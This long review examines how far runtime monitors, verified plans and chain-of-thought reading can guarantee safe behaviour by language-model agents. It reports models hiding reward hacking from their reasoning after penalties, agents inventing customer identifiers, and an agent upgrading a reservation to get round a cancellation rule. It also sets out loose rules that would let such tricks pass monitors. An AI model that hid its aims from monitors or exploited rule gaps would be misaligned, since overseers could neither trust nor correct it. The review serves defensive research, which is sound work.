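Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output. In a common test, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

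The results vary widely. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and found faithfulness rates as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a spread of 50 percentage points among open-weight models. Its highest rates, 77.7 and 79.4 per cent, were for two types of hint that involved breaking rules. Those rates are encouraging for anyone who reads reasoning to catch misconduct, but the models still failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in five. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that faithfulness also depends on how a cue reaches the model.

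These tests may underestimate how informative the reasoning is. *Lie to Me* cites work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, for example if the hint's influence shows indirectly in the steps. The tests also use questions that a model could answer without writing out its reasoning. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes Google DeepMind research showing that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task.

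OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* paper, from March 2025, gives a practical argument for reading an agent's reasoning. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. As OpenAI scaled up training, its agents found more complex hacks that were harder to detect. A monitor that reads the reasoning can be "far more accurate" than one that sees only the actions, according to the paper's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. But when OpenAI heavily trained models to keep bad intentions out of their reasoning, the models learned to hide those intentions and kept hacking.

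Google later found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning, and gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

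The run was small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by associated words, fell by 61 per cent, but features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

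If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, shortcuts the model did not mention became about four times as common, while those it did mention fell by only about 10 per cent. Someone who just counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. But the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so reading its reasoning remained useful.

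A guarantee about written reasoning would mean that the text contains no sign of a forbidden aim. A developer can achieve this by teaching the model not to write such aims down, even if it still has them. The guarantee is more useful if the developer has never trained the model on the content of its reasoning, and if the model needs to reason in writing to do the task.

Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. Thinking done this way leaves no text for a monitor to read.

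### Stated plans

A plan is easier to check than free-form reasoning, because it lists steps that software can compare with what the agent does next. It also seems closest to what Dennis and colleagues call an intention. In Gwendolen, however, the interpreter carries out the plan the agent selected. A language model's plan is usually just more text in its input, which makes some actions more likely but doesn't compel any.

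*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examines how well programming agents follow plans that people give them. It analyses 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, using four language models and eight variations of the plan. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete. A standard plan helped them solve more problems, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, so an agent that follows its plan closely isn't necessarily working well.

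Agents can also depart from plans they wrote themselves. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures this with adherence, the share of needed steps that the agent completes within its allotted number of actions, and full-plan completion, the share of runs in which it completes all of them. The difference matters for safety because an agent that completes nine out of ten needed steps in every run has 90 per cent adherence but never completes a full plan. If the kettle agent always skips "check the photo", it refunds every customer who complains.

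Both measures count only needed steps, because it is sometimes right for an agent to depart from its plan. If the photo shows an undamaged kettle, for example, the agent should abandon its plan to refund the price. Since an agent may depart from its plan, a proof that the plan is safe covers only the runs in which the agent follows it. To extend the proof to every run, other software must either carry out the plan or block any step that isn't in it.

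### Tool calls

The tool call is the last thing the model produces before something happens outside it. Software can read the name of the function and every value the model has filled in, and can refuse to run it. There is no question of how well the call predicts the action, because the call is the action, at least on the agent's side. A guarantee about it could take the form

□(call(a) → permitted(a)),

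which means that the agent's software never carries out a call that the rules don't permit. If "permitted" depends only on the call and on records that the software can read, the formula needs no operator for belief or intention. A verifier has to show that the check applies the rules correctly and that no call can bypass it. The result then holds for any language model, including one that hides its aims, and remains valid if the shop replaces the model.

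Checking an agent's calls against a set of rules can guarantee that its actions are permitted, but not that its intentions are good. Suppose a shop allows refunds up to the price of the order. One agent refunds £40 because the customer's photo shows a crack, and another refunds £40 because it followed a hidden instruction in the customer's message. The two calls are identical, so the check permits both. If the rules also require the item to be damaged, someone other than the model must confirm the damage. Otherwise, the model can satisfy the rule by writing "damaged: yes" in the call.

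Calls that are harmless separately can also do damage together. The kettle agent may need to read customers' addresses and send emails, but it should not email the addresses to a stranger. A check that considers each call separately would miss this, so the rules must refer to earlier calls. The check must also interpret a call exactly as the operating system will, or it could permit a command like the one that wiped the Cursor user's drive.

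### Intent as a written purpose

An agent can also misuse its permissions without any attack. An employee might ask the shop's agent to write a school essay, or to compile a mailing list for a friend's business from records the agent is allowed to read. Copty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, want security software to detect such cases by comparing the agent's behaviour with the purpose it was deployed for.

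They put this purpose in a document called an Intent Profile. It is based on the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration, which take precedence in that order if they conflict. The profile states the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, how it may use its tools and data, and when it must refuse or ask for help. The user's request is not a trusted source, because the user may be mistaken or malicious.

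An agent preserves intent if every observable step it takes is consistent with its profile in the context of that step. Analysing a malicious prompt could be consistent with a security agent's profile but not with a travel planner's. "Intent" here means what the people who deployed the agent want from it, not the model's own aims. A model that follows its profile only because it is waiting for a chance to steal therefore preserves intent until it takes that chance.

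Someone or something still has to judge whether each step is consistent with the profile, and Copty and colleagues use another language model for this. In their first experiment, it classified 887 invented requests to 35 agents as legitimate, outside the agent's purpose, deliberate misuse or attacks. They scored its results from 0 to 100 per cent, with missed cases and false alarms both lowering the score. The model scored 45 per cent when given the original policies and configuration, and 79 per cent when given a profile extracted from the same material. For requests outside the agent's purpose, the score rose from 8 to 76 per cent.

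They also tested a profile-based monitor on more than 10,000 simulated runs in which agents handled email, travel, banking or workplace chat. Nearly all the runs contained an attack, and the monitor had to detect which attacks had succeeded. At its standard setting, it caught 93.3 per cent of the successful attacks, but about a quarter of its alarms were false. A rival monitor that compares actions with the user's request caught 91.2 per cent, and only 4 per cent of its alarms were false. The profile-based monitor was better at ranking runs by how suspicious they were, scoring a successful attack above another run 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 90.9 per cent for its rival.

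Copty and colleagues state that their monitor doesn't guarantee that intent is preserved. They assume the source documents are authentic but not necessarily complete, so the profile may miss a restriction that nobody wrote down. Language models wrote the requests in the first experiment, and the policies were short summaries rather than the scattered documents a real company has. Only 97 of the simulated runs had no attack, which is too few to show how often the monitor would interrupt an agent doing ordinary work.

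## What do runtime monitors on language-model agents guarantee?

A runtime monitor can stop a language-model agent from making a forbidden tool call, whatever the model intends. But many company rules concern the order of calls, and if the monitor keeps blocking an agent's calls, the agent may never finish its task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a system that tries to prove that the agent's plan obeys the rules before the agent starts, then monitors every call while it works.

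### A cancelled flight

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The airline allows this only if the customer hasn't yet flown any part of the trip. Soteria expresses such rules as formulas about the trace, a record of every tool call with its inputs and result. This rule is

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ reservation(c′) = reservation(c) ∧ result(c′) = true,

which means that before every call c that cancels a reservation, there is a call c′ to a tool named NoFlown, for the same reservation, that returned "true". Rules can also concern where a value came from. A refund, for example, might have to use an amount from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so that the model can't make one up. Each tool also has a contract stating what inputs it needs and what it promises to return.

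Before calling any tool, the language model writes a plan as a guarded transition system. Each state is a stage of the procedure, and each transition between states makes at most one tool call. A guard is a condition that decides which transition to take. He and colleagues give an example of a faulty plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

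This plan never calls NoFlown. Soteria detects the omission with Dafny, an automatic program verifier. Dafny first checks that every call satisfies its tool's contract and that the plan can't get stuck. The guards "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every number, so this plan can always continue. Dafny then checks the rules on every path through the plan, using a numbered log of the calls to each tool. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log for Cancel has one entry and the log for NoFlown is empty, so the rule is false and the proof fails. Soteria sends the model the rule that the plan broke, and the model can try again up to eight times.

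Long requests are harder to plan correctly, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. It verifies each sub-plan separately, and larger plans can then use that sub-plan like a tool. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes in full, Soteria proceeds with the best partly verified one and warns the model about the rules it could not prove the plan follows.

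The model that carries out the plan may still depart from it, because Soteria shows it a flowchart of the remaining steps but normally doesn't force it to follow them. Suppose the model looks up the reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor provisionally adds the cancellation call to the trace, finds no earlier call to NoFlown, blocks the cancellation and returns the reason to the model. The model then calls NoFlown, which returns "true", and tries again. This time the monitor allows the cancellation.

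Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the calls the plan provides for at that point. If the customer asked about another reservation during the cancellation, strict mode would block the harmless lookup that normal mode would allow.

The monitor keeps forbidden calls out of the trace, whatever the model plans and however many calls it makes. The trace starts empty, so at first it breaks no rule about forbidden calls, and the monitor allows a call only if adding it to the trace would break no such rule. This argument assumes that every call goes through the monitor and that the trace is accurate. It doesn't cover rules that depend on a call's own result, because the monitor can't finish checking those until the call has run.

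A monitor can't make an agent do something just by blocking calls. One rule requires an agent that writes a file to read it back afterwards. The agent can't read the file back until it has written it, so the monitor has to allow the write. Soteria deals with this by proving that every successful path through the plan includes the later read. It also checks for unmet duties at the end of the task, which can detect a missing read, but only after the agent has stopped.

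### What "100%" covers

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. In 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, the agent talked to a simulated customer. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and command lines. Four models attempted every task: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. With Soteria, conformance was 100 per cent for all four models, meaning that no agent broke a rule in any task. Without Soteria, or with one of three other safeguards, conformance was at most 93 per cent.

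Soteria's safe success rate, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. The table compares Soteria with the same models without any safeguard.

| Model and benchmark | Completed without a safeguard | Completed without a safeguard, no rule broken | Completed with Soteria, no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
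| Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, airline | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Haiku 4.5, Toolathlon | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |

In the retail tasks, Opus did the work much better with a plan. Without one, it often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when.

On Toolathlon, however, both models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it. Soteria scores higher there only because the score does not count tasks in which the agent broke a rule. Some of these rules enforce good habits, such as listing a folder's contents before writing to it. An agent that skips this step but writes a correct file fails by this measure, although its user may be satisfied.

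The conformance result is also more robust than the success rates, most of which come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three corrections to each plan instead of eight. Soteria averaged a safe success rate of 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec, a rival monitor, averaged 48.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria's conformance remained at 100 per cent in all five runs, while AgentSpec's averaged 91.2 per cent.

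That consistency is expected, because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules that the researchers use to score the results. A lower figure would have indicated a fault in the monitor or a required action that the agent didn't take. The results without the monitor are more informative. With verified plans and sub-plans alone, conformance on airline tasks was 80 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 58 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Most plans were sound, but the models didn't always follow them. The guarantee therefore came from the monitor, although the plans did help the agents complete their tasks.

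"100%" therefore means that the recorded tool calls satisfied the written formulas, given the results the tools returned. It doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer, whether the airline's database is right, or what goes wrong after the monitor has approved a call. For example, if the database wrongly shows that the customer hasn't flown, the cancellation still satisfies the formulas.

Soteria also costs more in conversations, because the model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Opus, an airline task cost about $0.80 on average under Soteria, compared with $0.32 without a safeguard. On Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

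### Other monitors

Four other systems differ from Soteria in what they check and when.

| System | What it checks | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria | The whole plan, then each call together with earlier calls | Before the task and before each call | A program verifier for the plan, direct evaluation of the rules for calls |
| Agent-C | Each call together with earlier calls and the tools' data | While the model is generating the call | A solver for logical formulas |
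| AgentSpec | A single event, such as an action or a change in the surroundings | When the event occurs | Conditions written as short programs |
| ShieldAgent | Each action, against the rules relevant to it | At each action | A planned series of checks using tools |
| VeriGuard | A policy program, then each action | Before deployment and before each action | A program verifier for the policy, a language model to read its inputs |

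*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C. In one of its examples, a customer wants to return a camera. An agent protected by DynaGuard, which uses a language model as its guard, looked up the order and disclosed the details before checking the customer's identity. Agent-C requires a successful identity check first. If the model starts to generate a forbidden call, Agent-C goes back and makes it generate something else. It can redo part of a call when the model's internals are available, but with commercial models it has to regenerate the whole call.

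Agent-C can improve task completion as well as conformance because it gives the agent a permitted alternative and not just a refusal. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised conformance from 77.4 to 100 per cent and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent and completion within the rules from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Open models' conformance rose more, from an average of 37.8 per cent without a safeguard to 82.3 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C.

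*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply whenever a household robot is about to pour something, and stop it if the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet. In simulated households, such rules prevented every dangerous task in ten categories of hazard. Without them, the agent carried out 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks in the worst category. The rules also reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

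When tested on an agent that writes and runs code, AgentSpec intercepted more than 90 per cent of risky programs and asked a person whether to run them. Wang and colleagues made these decisions themselves and let through programs they judged harmless. A rule of this kind guarantees only that someone will be asked. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so the results don't show how well AgentSpec handles dangers that nobody has listed. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 71 per cent of the household hazards and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

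*ShieldAgent* (2025) relies more on judgement while the agent is running. It collects the rules that apply to an action, plans a series of checks and uses tools to decide whether each condition in the rules is true. Its verdict is only as reliable as those decisions. It also stores successful series of checks for reuse.

### A proof with a language model in front of it

VeriGuard has the same weakness in a less obvious place. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with a request in ordinary English, such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model turns it into a short Python program and a set of formal conditions. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove

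{conditions on the inputs} program {conditions on the result},

which means that if the inputs satisfy their conditions, the program will finish and its result will satisfy the conditions on results.

While the agent is running, another call to a language model fills in the program's inputs from the agent's text. VeriGuard's prompt contains an example of this step. The text is a request to email alex@example.com and Dona Jhonson. The expected output lists her address as dona@example.com, which doesn't appear in the text. If her real address were outside the company, the verified program would approve an email it should block. The proof would still be correct, like the proof about the cruise-control agent when "safe" is miscalculated.

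Nevertheless, VeriGuard performed well in tests. Attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 51.9 per cent of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. A simpler guard, which asked a language model whether each action obeyed the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 63.3 per cent under VeriGuard. The formal proof doesn't seem to explain VeriGuard's success against the attacks, because Miculicich and colleagues report that the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before they added the proof.

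How the monitor responded to a violation made a large difference. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and letting it make a new plan preserved 62.1 per cent of tasks, but 11.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Doing this and also blocking the offending tool call gave the best results.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that blocking forbidden calls did little to help agents complete tasks safely. The study covered 2,970 simulated conversations on airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of Soteria's customer-service benchmark. The agents used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

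In the simplest design, the model's calls ran unchecked. In Triad, the same model also planned each step and then served as the verifier of its own calls. Triad-Safety added explicit safety rules to the verifier's instructions. Verifiers intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden calls, yet the safe success rate was below 5 per cent in most settings. Sah and colleagues also report recovery rates, the chance that an agent completes its task after the verifier has blocked it at least once, ranging from 21 per cent down to almost zero.

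The 94 per cent figure is a share of actions, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of episodes. Sah and colleagues define it as the probability that the verifier intercepts a forbidden proposal, and give 94.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. It can't be the share of episodes in which the verifier intervened, because the model had 345 retail episodes in each design with a verifier, and at most 188 of them involved any intervention.

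The name "verifier tax" suggests that verification reduced safe success, but the results do not show this:

| Safe success rate | No verifier | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero with or without a verifier, and verification left it unchanged or slightly higher. But verification did require more computing. Sah and colleagues found that agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

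Most of the violations in retail came from invented identifiers. In one episode, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345, and the system gave it access to an account. The agent then completed the task without establishing who the customer was.

A verifier would probably have approved this call. Its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for data, because the agent needs those tools to identify the customer, and did not include checking where the name had come from. This may explain how an agent could have 94 per cent of its forbidden calls intercepted and still break a rule in almost every task it completed. The 94 per cent figure probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers.

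If the verifier rejected a proposal three times in a row, the system accepted the last version by default, so the verifier could not guarantee that every accepted proposal had passed its check. This happened in only 28 episodes, less than 1.5 per cent of those with a verifier, and only one of the 28 succeeded. Sah and colleagues calculated that treating all 28 as failures would hardly change the results.

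The recovery figures are weaker evidence. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the recovery rate of zero is based on three episodes in which the verifier had rejected a call on safety grounds. Across all episodes with a verifier, agents succeeded in 18.7 per cent of those where it rejected a call and nothing else went wrong, compared with 21.3 per cent of those with no rejection or error. These figures include tasks completed by breaking a rule, but they suggest that a rejection alone did little to stop an agent from finishing.

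*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, draws the stronger conclusion that the safe success rate is low because agents look for another unsafe route once a verifier has blocked the first. The John Doe episode doesn't support this, because that agent had no verifier and nothing had blocked it. The survey also notes that nobody has independently replicated the study's figures.

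### Whether Soteria avoids the tax

Soteria's results show that a strict monitor doesn't have to prevent an agent from finishing its work. When He and colleagues added the monitor to agents that already had verified plans and sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate on airline tasks rose from 54 to 60 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at 62 per cent.

Results with the other safeguards they tested suggest that the plan is important. Opus completed 53.5 per cent of retail tasks with no safeguard, but only 35.1 to 44.7 per cent with each of three safeguards that block calls without providing a verified plan, so blocking reduced completion there. The effect on airline tasks was mixed. He and colleagues didn't test Soteria's own monitor without a plan, which would have shown more directly how much the plan helps an agent recover.

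But the two studies define a safe task differently. Sah and colleagues count a violation when an agent invents an identifier or makes an irreversible change without asking the customer to confirm it. Soteria's trace contains tool calls but not the conversation. Its retail rules require the agent to search for the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before changing anything. A search for John Doe satisfies that requirement, and no rule compares the name with what the customer wrote or requires the customer's confirmation.

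Sah and colleagues propose rejecting any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. Soteria has such rules for reservation numbers, which must match an earlier lookup. These rules can't protect the first search, because the customer's name has to come from the conversation. A monitor could check the name too if the trace included the customer's messages.

The models were also very different. Sah and colleagues used models with 9 and 20 billion parameters, whose overall success rates never reached 30 per cent even when broken rules didn't count against them. Opus completed more than half of its airline and retail tasks without help. Testing whether Soteria avoids the tax would require running it with the small models or scoring its conversations by the stricter definition of a violation.

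### Translating a policy into rules

All these guarantees depend on someone correctly translating a written policy into formal rules. The most widely cited evidence suggests that language models do this poorly. On one benchmark, according to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o without examples or extra training got the meaning right in 24.8 per cent of translations, and the best model trained for the task did so in 34.2 per cent.

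The benchmark *Planetarium* (2024) asks models to translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations appeared valid in 94.4 per cent of cases, so most of its errors would have passed a check of form alone. But the problems concern stacking blocks and robots that carry objects or paint floors, not company policies, and the models are more than two years old. The result is better evidence that a valid formula can have the wrong meaning than of how often this happens now.

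Dantas and colleagues are also cautious about the figure. They give the evidence for it their lowest certainty rating, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven of the nine main claims they assess, including the verifier tax, get this rating. A later check found ten eligible studies that their search had missed, including *ShieldAgent*.

He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, then compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours for each benchmark. This produced 24 rules for airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. They still had to correct some rules and add missing ones when they examined the results.

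Several of the rules in their final list are looser than the policy:

- **Insurance.** The rule allows a customer with insurance to cancel for any reason. A sample plan in the same paper also requires the reason to be health or the weather.
- **Compensation.** The policy grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount in either case.
- **Deleting files.** The rule against destructive commands looks for particular strings, such as "rm -rf". It would miss "rm -r -f", which does the same thing, and it would not recognise "rmdir", the command that wiped the Cursor user's drive.

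A loose rule can also permit a workaround. In one test without a safeguard, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since the airline lets business passengers cancel. The policy doesn't permit this workaround, according to He and colleagues. Soteria would have blocked that cancellation because the agent hadn't called NoFlown. But the rule about who may cancel only requires an earlier lookup that shows a business-class reservation, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, called NoFlown and then cancelled would satisfy every cancellation rule on the list.

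Agent-C has a similar gap. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. For gift cards, the formula that Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation only checks that the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Unless another rule or the refund tool checks who owns the card, a fraudster could have the money sent to someone else's card.

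Such errors are hard to notice from a monitor's own reports. People complain when an overly strict rule blocks legitimate requests, but when a rule is too loose, the monitor allows calls it should block and counts them as conforming. Miculicich and colleagues therefore make the soundness of VeriGuard's proofs depend on a person checking that the formal conditions express what the user meant.

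## How much does uncertain execution weaken a guarantee about decisions?

An agent can satisfy a guarantee about its decisions and still cause harm if something goes wrong when a decision is carried out. People usually want to infer from such a guarantee that the outcome will be safe, but each way execution can fail makes that inference less certain.

### What can go wrong after a sound decision

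| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A belief is false or out of date | An agent sends a parcel to the address it remembers, but the customer moved last month. |
| The world changes between check and action | An agent sees that some data has passed a quality test. Before it publishes the data, a second test fails. |
| A tool fails silently or does something else | An agent tells an editor to replace lines 10 to 20. Someone has just added a line above them, so the editor overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. |
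| Another agent acts at the same time | Two agents both see that one machine is free, and both start a job on it. |
| A side effect appears later | An agent closes an account that nobody seems to use. At the end of the month, the program that pays salaries can't log in. |

In the first four examples, the agent relied on something that was false by the time it mattered, so fresher information or exclusive control could have prevented the harm. Checking the idle account again would not have helped, because it was idle that day. An incident can also combine several kinds of failure, as when Gemini CLI misjudged the result of one command and then relied on that mistake for the next.

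### Three layers and their reliabilities

To calculate the loss, one has to divide the path from decision to outcome into parts whose reliability somebody could measure. In May 2026, a group of researchers proposed a division into three layers for language-model agents:

- The **decision** layer checks the agent's plan against the user's request, permissions and policies before anything happens.
- The **operating conditions** layer checks that the world is currently in a state in which the agent may act.
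- The **execution** layer monitors the action while it happens, and corrects or stops it.

In the group's example, a carer asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The decision layer rejects any plan that disturbs residents during rest periods. The operating conditions layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is in progress, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The execution layer stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it. Assume-guarantee contracts connect the layers, so each layer relies on the guarantees of the one before it.

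Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the decision layer keeps its guarantee 990 times, the operating conditions layer 980 times and the execution layer 970 times. Their reliabilities are then 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and they fail in 10, 20 and 30 tasks. In the worst case, these are 60 different tasks, which leaves 940 in which every layer holds. In general,

P(all hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

which gives 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94. This floor requires no assumption about how the failures are related. If the layers fail independently, one can multiply their reliabilities instead, and 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 is 0.941.

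The chain rule of probability covers every case:

P(all hold) = P(decision) × P(conditions, given decision) × P(execution, given both).

The second factor is the share of tasks with a good decision in which the operating conditions layer also holds. The third is the share of tasks meeting both of these requirements in which the execution layer holds too.

| How the failures are related | Decision | Conditions, given decision | Execution, given both | All hold |
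|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0.99 | 970/990 ≈ 0.980 | 940/970 ≈ 0.969 | 0.940 |
| They are independent | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.941 |
| They coincide as often as possible | 0.99 | 980/990 ≈ 0.990 | 970/980 ≈ 0.990 | 0.970 |

The floor is only about a tenth of a percentage point below the independent result, because independent failures this rare almost never occur together. A team can also avoid assuming independence by measuring each layer only on tasks where the earlier layers held. By the chain rule, multiplying these measurements is correct however the failures are related.

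A perfect proof about the agent's decisions would raise their reliability from 0.99 to 1, but the floor would rise only from 0.94 to 0.95, so up to one task in twenty could still end badly. At these values, a team would gain more from improving the other two layers.

When a task succeeds only if every layer works, it is better for failures to coincide, because two failures in the same task still ruin only one task. Coinciding failures are worse when the layers are backups for each other. Two monitors that each miss one dangerous action in 100 will both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they always make the same errors. Shared errors are a real risk when the same language model serves as both monitors.

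The group's example uses reliabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, loosely based on published tests of other systems, and gives a floor of 0.77. The group also warns that nobody can yet estimate such numbers properly for language-model agents, because each step in a run depends on the steps before it, which breaks the usual statistical assumptions, and because a team has to measure everything again when it changes the model.

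The group also claims that strengthening one layer can't compensate for a weakness in another. In its example, the middle layer loses 15 percentage points, more than the other two together could gain. But a gain in another layer can offset a smaller loss. If the second layer's reliability falls from 0.98 to 0.97 and the third's rises from 0.97 to 0.98, both the floor and the product stay the same.

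### An error in one of the bounds

The proposal includes a formula, labelled B2, that is meant to improve on the floor by adding the probability that each pair of layers fails together:

If three conditions hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then P(all hold) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 + P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − P(all three fail).

The formula is wrong as printed. Suppose a single fault with probability 0.1 disables all three layers, and nothing else ever fails. Each layer then has a reliability of 0.9, and each pair fails together with probability 0.1. The formula gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3 = 1.0, which would mean the system never fails, but its true reliability is 0.9.

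B2 leaves out the probability that all three layers fail together. The first part of the formula subtracts this probability three times, once for each layer, and the second part adds it back three times, once for each pair. The exact calculation then subtracts it once more. Without that last step, B2 is an upper bound on the system's reliability, not a lower bound. In the group's own worked example, B2 gives "at least" 0.830, but the exact formula gives 0.826.

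A correct version adds only the two largest of the three pair probabilities. It counts all of one layer's failures, then the second layer's failures that aren't shared with the first, then the third layer's failures that aren't shared with the second. This count includes every failed task at least once, so it can't underestimate the failures. In the example with the common fault, the corrected formula gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is exactly right. In the group's example it gives 0.81, which is below 0.826.

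The same example has another inconsistency. The chain rule is also exact, but it gives a different result, 0.857, because its inputs contradict those of the other formulas. Its figures imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3 per cent of tasks, while the other formulas use 2 per cent.

### Fifty steps in a row

Small chances of failure add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that 50 steps all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent. The table also gives the lower bound that holds without independence, which is 1 minus 50 times the probability that a step fails.

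| Reliability of each step | All 50 succeed if independent | Floor without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.941 | 4.8% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 95.1% | 95% |

The first row uses the product of the three layers. Even when the layers seem reliable enough for one action, an agent would almost never complete 50 actions without a failure.

These figures assume that one failed step ruins the task, but agents often notice an error and try again. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, the effective success rate of each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises from 60.5 to 95.1 per cent. If the agent notices every failure but can only stop, 39.5 per cent of tasks remain unfinished, but detection prevents the agent from continuing after an error.

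### Changes between check and use

A time-of-check to time-of-use error is a computer science term for a failure that happens because something changed after it was last checked. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark for studying these errors in language-model agents. The benchmark uses 66 everyday tasks involving banking, workplace chat, travel and office work, each of which needs at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent would read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it hadn't changed.

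Three defences were tested on an agent using GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 25 per cent of them in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. Combining two tool calls into one worked much better at shortening the time between the two actions, because the model no longer had to run between them.

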